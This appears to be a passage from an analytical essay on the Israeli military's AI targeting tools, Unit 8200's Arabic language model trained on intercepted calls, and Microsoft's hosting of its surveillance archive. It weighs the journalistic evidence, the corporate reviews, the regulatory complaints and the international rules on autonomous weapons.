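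After the first stories on the Gospel, Sylvia argued that a model of this kind had a limited role in targeting. By July 2024 the reporting on Lavender had challenged many of his assumptions, and he concluded that the IDF was using AI to find more targets faster, not to choose them better. He based this partly on the number of strikes, which is suggestive, but a military with many analysts and loose rules could also have carried out that many. He also saw no reason to doubt the accuracy of the IDF's casualty estimates, given the quality of Israeli intelligence. That judgement looks weaker now, because five months later the Times's sources described the phone formula.

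Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, states the same conclusion more firmly. He wants militaries to disclose how they develop and use such models and to train analysts in the models' limits. He also calls for enforceable international accountability.

Elliott thinks the IDF is mostly describing what the tools are for and how the process is supposed to work, while the officers are describing what people did with the tools after 7 October. He argues that the process broke down, citing the IDF's own count of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most 50 lawyers served at the headquarters running the war, and Elliott guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each would have had about 17 minutes per target, and Elliott found it implausible that they could do proper reviews at that pace.

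The Times's reporting weakens this calculation. In the first days the air force was striking targets from a bank that officers had researched before the war, so lawyers may already have seen many of them. Elliott allowed for some of this, but he argued that even a familiar target needs a new estimate of civilian harm.

A former US military lawyer named Cox attacked the article in the comments on Opinio Juris. Cox, who had taken part in thousands of target reviews, said that a lawyer need not see every file. He also said that intelligence and operations staff should work together, whereas Elliott wanted a firewall between them. Cox distrusted the anonymous sources and thought the facts were equally consistent with a military that cares about the law and uses technology to comply with it. Elliott replied that urgency can justify shortcuts when troops are in danger, but that Israel had no troops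 on the ground in Gaza on 8 October. Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers does not prove that an attack was unlawful. But his more favourable interpretation became harder to defend in December, when the Times described the order on 20 civilians and the Post described the weaker rule on corroboration.

Mimran also defends the tools, with reservations. He and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, call them a "very preliminary" part of the process, and he says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send proposed targets back. He thinks Western militaries must adopt AI, though he told Dwoskin that it had transformed the pace of targeting but not the quality. Human Rights Watch objects to the method itself, positive unlabeled learning, which it considers inadequate for informing decisions about who is a lawful target. They disagree about whether resemblance to known militants counts as evidence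 at all. Resemblance is a very weak reason to kill someone, though it may be a reasonable way to decide whom to investigate.

Other critics blame the bombing policy more than the software. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argues that Israel designed the attacks to shock the civilian population, so they were not indiscriminate. Downey (2025) contends in *The alibi of AI* that military AI helps excuse wars that governments choose for political reasons. Sylvia blames targeting failures "solely on human choices".

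The timing supports their argument. Israel's military leaders made every low-ranking fighter a target and set the limit of 20 within hours of the Hamas attack, while the pre-war target bank was still full. No program made either decision, but the software still mattered. Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes times the average number of civilians killed in each, and the order mainly raised the average. Once the bank ran low, automated tools helped officers find enough new targets to keep the number of strikes high. Commanders could not have approved many of the attacks on family homes under the old limits, and their staff would have found far fewer men to attack without the software.

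### Governments and the rules on autonomous weapons

In April 2024, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was deeply troubled by the reports and that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to "the cold calculation of algorithms" (UN Geneva, 2024). John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, told CNN that the United States was looking into Israel's use of Lavender, according to UPI.

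Two other events were not results of the stories, though they are easily mistaken for them. The military halved its limit of 20 more than three weeks before +972's first article on the Gospel. Sariel announced in September 2024 that he would step down, five months after the Guardian named him, but Dwoskin links his decision to questions about the intelligence failures before 7 October.

Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that Israel had not joined a non-binding declaration on military AI and had abstained on a UN resolution about autonomous weapons in December 2023. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asks for states' views. The resolution is broad enough to cover software like Lavender, but it does not bind states.

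States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so the Guardian's reporting did not start these talks. A review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the decision leaves the instrument's content and legal status open.

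Before the conference, Travers (2026) had asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what such an instrument would mean for algorithmic warfare. It would probably mean little for the systems in Gaza. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) observe in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that UN expert groups have focused narrowly on fully autonomous weapons, while the Gospel and Lavender are decision-support tools. Even in the officers' account, a person approved each name.

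The drafters could widen the rules to require meaningful human control over the choice of targets, and specify that a 20-second approval does not count as control. Some campaigners would welcome this. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots responded to the Geneva decision by warning about "AI in the targeting cycle" as well as weapons. But to enforce such a rule, an inspector would have to know how long an officer looked at each target, what information he had and whether he could refuse. The IDF and the officers disagree about these facts, so the rule would also have to require militaries to record each review and show the records to someone outside the military.

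Human Rights Watch argues that forces violate the existing law of war, and may commit war crimes, if they act on Lavender's output without enough scrutiny and harm civilians. Scharf and Bazzy think it is hard to decide under existing law whether to prosecute programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors.

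## Leaked documents and a public talk: the language model and Microsoft's cloud

For their 2025 stories, Davies and Abraham drew on a public conference talk in which an intelligence officer described the language model, and on internal Microsoft documents, obtained by the Guardian, about the company's dealings with Unit 8200. The Lavender articles had no evidence of either kind. The most serious claims in the 2025 stories, about how the military used the technology, still came from anonymous officers.

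### A language model for spoken Arabic

A large language model learns the patterns of a language by predicting words in a huge body of text, and can then summarise, translate and answer questions, as ChatGPT does. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the partner version of the Guardian's March 2025 article, reported that Unit 8200 was training such a model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources who knew about the work confirmed that the model existed.

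Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff had already spoken about the language model in 2024 at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv, where he presented himself as the project's lead. He said the army set up a team to study military uses of the technology after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He said the team first thought of replacing intelligence officers with AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. That was an early hope, and he may have been trying to impress the audience, so it isn't evidence that the army built such a system.

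The team soon ran into two obstacles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit run it on an internal, offline system. And the models available at the time could handle only standard Arabic, the language of books, news and official business. Palestinians talk to each other in dialect, which differs from standard Arabic in vocabulary and grammar, and very little transcribed dialect is online. Sayedoff said the army needed a model trained "on the dialects that hate us". According to The Jerusalem Post, these included Lebanese as well as Palestinian Arabic.

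Unit 8200 could fill the gap because it records private conversations. One source gave the example of a caller telling someone to come outside because a lift is waiting by the school. The call is worthless as intelligence, but "for a model like this, it's gold". Training a model on ordinary speech therefore gives an agency a reason to keep the calls of people it doesn't suspect. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected to this in particular, because the army could later use the finished tool to cast suspicion on the same people.

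Sayedoff spoke of "psychotic amounts" of data. The only figure for the amount, 100 billion words of Arabic, comes from a single source, and only some of those words came from surveillance of Palestinians. Saying that many words at 150 a minute would take about 11 million hours. An agency that intercepts the calls of millions of people could plausibly collect that much.

The rest of the account is better supported. The sources said that after 7 October, reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit and brought skills it had lacked. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed under his own name that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve service had no connection to the company.

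### Questions about individuals

Goshen thought language models mainly appealed to intelligence agencies because they could combine information from many sources. An officer using keyword search has to guess which words a suspect used and then read the results. With a chatbot, the officer could ask whether two people had ever met, or whether someone had committed a particular act. Such a system typically searches the files for relevant passages and has the model write an answer from them, though neither Sayedoff nor the sources described Unit 8200's design in that much detail.

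Goshen also conceded that such models often produce answers that make no sense, an error known as hallucination. Plausible false answers are more dangerous than nonsensical ones, which an officer will notice. To catch a false statement that two men met in March, the officer would have to go back to the original calls, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said that a tool like this might detect threats that people miss but could also draw false connections, sometimes with very serious consequences.

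In the West Bank, the person affected would have little chance to correct the mistake. Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial and on evidence it does not disclose. A detainee who never learns that a program linked him to a militant cannot show that the link was wrong.

The reporters did not establish that the army had started using the model, which their sources said was still being trained in the second half of 2024. The arrests in the article involve smaller language models that Unit 8200 already had, which transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Two sources said the army uses these models to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders who know no Arabic can read the results and pick people to arrest. One source said that sometimes "it's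 just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

Intelligence sources told the reporters that accuracy was not necessarily the most pressing issue in the West Bank, because the smaller tools had already made arrests much more frequent. If officers need only a vague suspicion to detain someone, even a perfectly accurate model would lead to more detentions, because it would find more remarks that could count as suspicious. +972 Magazine predicts that the large model will increase arrests further, which is a reasonable extrapolation from the smaller tools.

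The IDF declined to answer specific questions, citing "the sensitive nature of the information". It said only that whenever it uses technological tools, professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the intelligence is as accurate as possible. It did not deny that the model existed, and Sayedoff's talk would have made a denial difficult.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The first Microsoft story, in January 2025, described a broad commercial relationship. According to +972 Magazine's later summary, dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the company had a presence in all of the country's major military infrastructure. The magazine and Local Call also reported that Microsoft's cloud and AI sales to the military rose steeply during the war. Through Azure, the army had also gained the use of OpenAI's language model, despite the earlier refusal. But sales records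 alone do not show how an army uses rented storage and translation software, which can serve payroll as well as intelligence.

The August 2025 story was about Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Yossi Sariel, then the unit's head, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters in November 2021. According to the reporters, Sariel won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area of Azure where the unit could keep its intelligence. Engineers from both organisations were working on it by early 2022.

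Before then, sources said, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it classed as suspects. With Azure it began storing the calls of millions. An officer who had served under Sariel described the approach as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel had adopted it after a wave of stabbings and car-rammings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, and an agency can't decide in advance whose calls to keep if anyone might turn out to be an attacker.

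Sources disagreed about whether the unit needed Microsoft's cloud. Some said the military's servers could not hold so much material. But one person familiar with the project said buying servers would have been much cheaper, and others disliked keeping sensitive intelligence abroad. Sariel was determined to go ahead, and the sources' accounts suggest that his enthusiasm mattered at least as much as a shortage of space.

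### What comes from documents and what from people

The documents provide the strongest evidence about the business relationship. Microsoft staff recorded daily contact with Unit 8200, called the partnership "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure and expected it to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. They also noted that the unit's leaders hoped to increase the stored data tenfold. According to the same records, Nadella called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it. The Guardian also reported that the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material.

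The evidence for what the archive contained and how it was used comes mainly from intelligence sources. +972 Magazine quotes no document that describes the files as Palestinians' phone calls, and the summaries of the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians. One source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of room for audio files and could easily have worked out the rest. His remark is weaker evidence about Nadella, who according to Microsoft spent only ten minutes in the meeting and could have approved a large contract in that time without asking what the unit would store.

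Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. The article does not link the archive to a particular strike or explain how much recorded calls contributed to choosing targets. The sources also described its use in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone there without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Several others insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

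Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. After publication, the IDF denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data. The denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own statements. In May 2025 the company had said it supplied Israel's defence ministry with Azure cloud services and AI translation, and in September it said its records showed the ministry using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

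### How large the archive was

The most precise figure from the leaked documents is 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands in July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine calls this "equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio". Dividing one number by the other shows where the hours came from:

11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours = 57.5 megabytes an hour

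57.5 megabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 128 kilobits a second

A computer that records telephone sound without compression measures it 8,000 times a second and typically uses 16 bits for each measurement, which also comes to 128 kilobits a second. Compressed music files commonly use the same rate. The match is so close that somebody almost certainly got the figure of 200 million hours by converting the storage volume at a standard rate, and nobody seems to have counted the hours of recordings.

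The true number of hours could be much higher or lower. Mobile networks often compress speech to about 12 kilobits a second, and at that rate 11,500 terabytes would hold about 2 billion hours. But the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and dozens of other units were Microsoft customers. If only a tenth of the data was uncompressed calls, the archive would contain 20 million hours.

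According to several Israeli sources, "a million calls an hour", the phrase in the Guardian's headline, was the project's goal, not a measured rate. Around the clock, it would mean 24 million calls a day, more than four for every resident of Gaza and the West Bank. Even a small fraction of that would be surveillance of a whole population. If calls average two minutes, uncompressed recordings at the full rate would fill 11,500 terabytes in 250 days. By July 2025 the unit had been working with Microsoft's engineers for more than three years, so it must have compressed the calls, deleted many of them or fallen well short of the goal.

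### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft was under pressure before the August story. On 15 May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or the company's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft also disclosed that it had given Israel limited emergency help to find hostages after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) treated the statement as an acknowledgement that Microsoft had sold the military advanced AI during the war.

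The review had large gaps. Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, but neither limit explains why the review missed an archive on Microsoft's own servers. Days after the statement, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in July a group of 60 investors demanded a review of how the company checks for misuse. The investors held $80 million in shares, a tiny part of a company valued at more than $3 trillion.

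On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second inquiry with an independent technical consultant. Microsoft said the article contained "additional and precise allegations", and that the company's standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. It promised to publish the inquiry's factual findings.

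Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote to employees on 25 September, before the inquiry had finished. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) said the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

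Smith's choice of word is accurate, because Microsoft never opened the ministry's files and worked only from its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. That evidence can confirm that the ministry rented a lot of space in the Netherlands, but not whether the files were phone calls or whether officers consulted them before a strike. Smith did not mention airstrikes. His account also reflects badly on the first review, since the company already held the records that supported the decision. The earlier investigators either did not examine them or did not know what to look for until the Guardian told them.

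### What Microsoft cut off and what it kept

Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by one unit within the defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit. He said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and his letter did not end the ministry's other subscriptions. WBUR overstated the change when it introduced its interview with Davies by saying that Microsoft had revoked the Israeli military's access to its cloud services. *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, was more accurate, describing a set of services used by a single unit.

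Rights groups thought the decision too narrow. Human Rights Watch (2025), along with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, published a letter on 10 October asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The following May several of the groups, joined by EFF, an American digital rights organisation, wrote again to ask for the findings Microsoft had promised nine months earlier. Soon afterwards, news outlets reported that the company had fired the general manager of its Israeli business. EFF complained that the public should not have to guess whether the inquiry was the reason.

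Davies and Abraham reported on 4 June 2026 that the inquiry was over and that Microsoft would tighten its human rights measures. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, credits the company with "firm steps" to change how it operates in Israel. It says Microsoft had found that its Israeli subsidiary's activities undermined its human rights policies and exposed it to possible prosecution in Europe.

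Even under tighter rules, if Microsoft will not look at what customers store, it has to judge them by what they buy, what they tell its staff and what outsiders report. Checks before a sale could help, because staff can ask why a signals intelligence agency wants so much storage for audio. Once the agency has the storage, Microsoft is likely to learn of misuse from a leak, as it did in 2025.

### Complaints to European regulators

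In a 2022 legal opinion that the reporters obtained, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The ministry feared that courts could order cloud companies to restrict the services they provided to Israel or to hand over data. The later complaints relied on a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data that a company's European operations process, wherever the people concerned live.

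The campaign group Ekō filed the first complaint in Ireland, the site of Microsoft's European headquarters, on 3 December 2025. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data* notes that the complaint followed the Guardian's report on the call archive. The complaint also contained new allegations. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025), Microsoft employees had told Ekō that the company helped to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. The Irish regulator confirmed that it had received the complaint and was assessing it.

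On 7 December 2026 Ekō and a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to act against Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to apply for permits to work, travel or get medical care. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that applicants submit fingerprints and photographs, and that permit holders must send a selfie with their location switched on to prove they have returned.

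The complaint does not appear to draw on Davies's work. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), Politico reported that the groups had submitted internal Microsoft documents from a whistleblower that link the app to data at a Microsoft site in the Dutch town of Middenmeer. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* describes this evidence as new and says that Amnesty International examined it. Amnesty's technologists confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. The app and the call archive are separate systems, so proof that Microsoft hosts the app would not show what Unit 8200 kept in the archive.

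Microsoft told Politico it took the allegations seriously and would answer regulators' questions. The Israeli defence ministry unit that runs the app said using it is "entirely voluntary" and Palestinians can get the same services in other ways. The groups say permit applicants have no choice. The regulator can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for a serious breach, so the maximum for Microsoft would be more than $11 billion.
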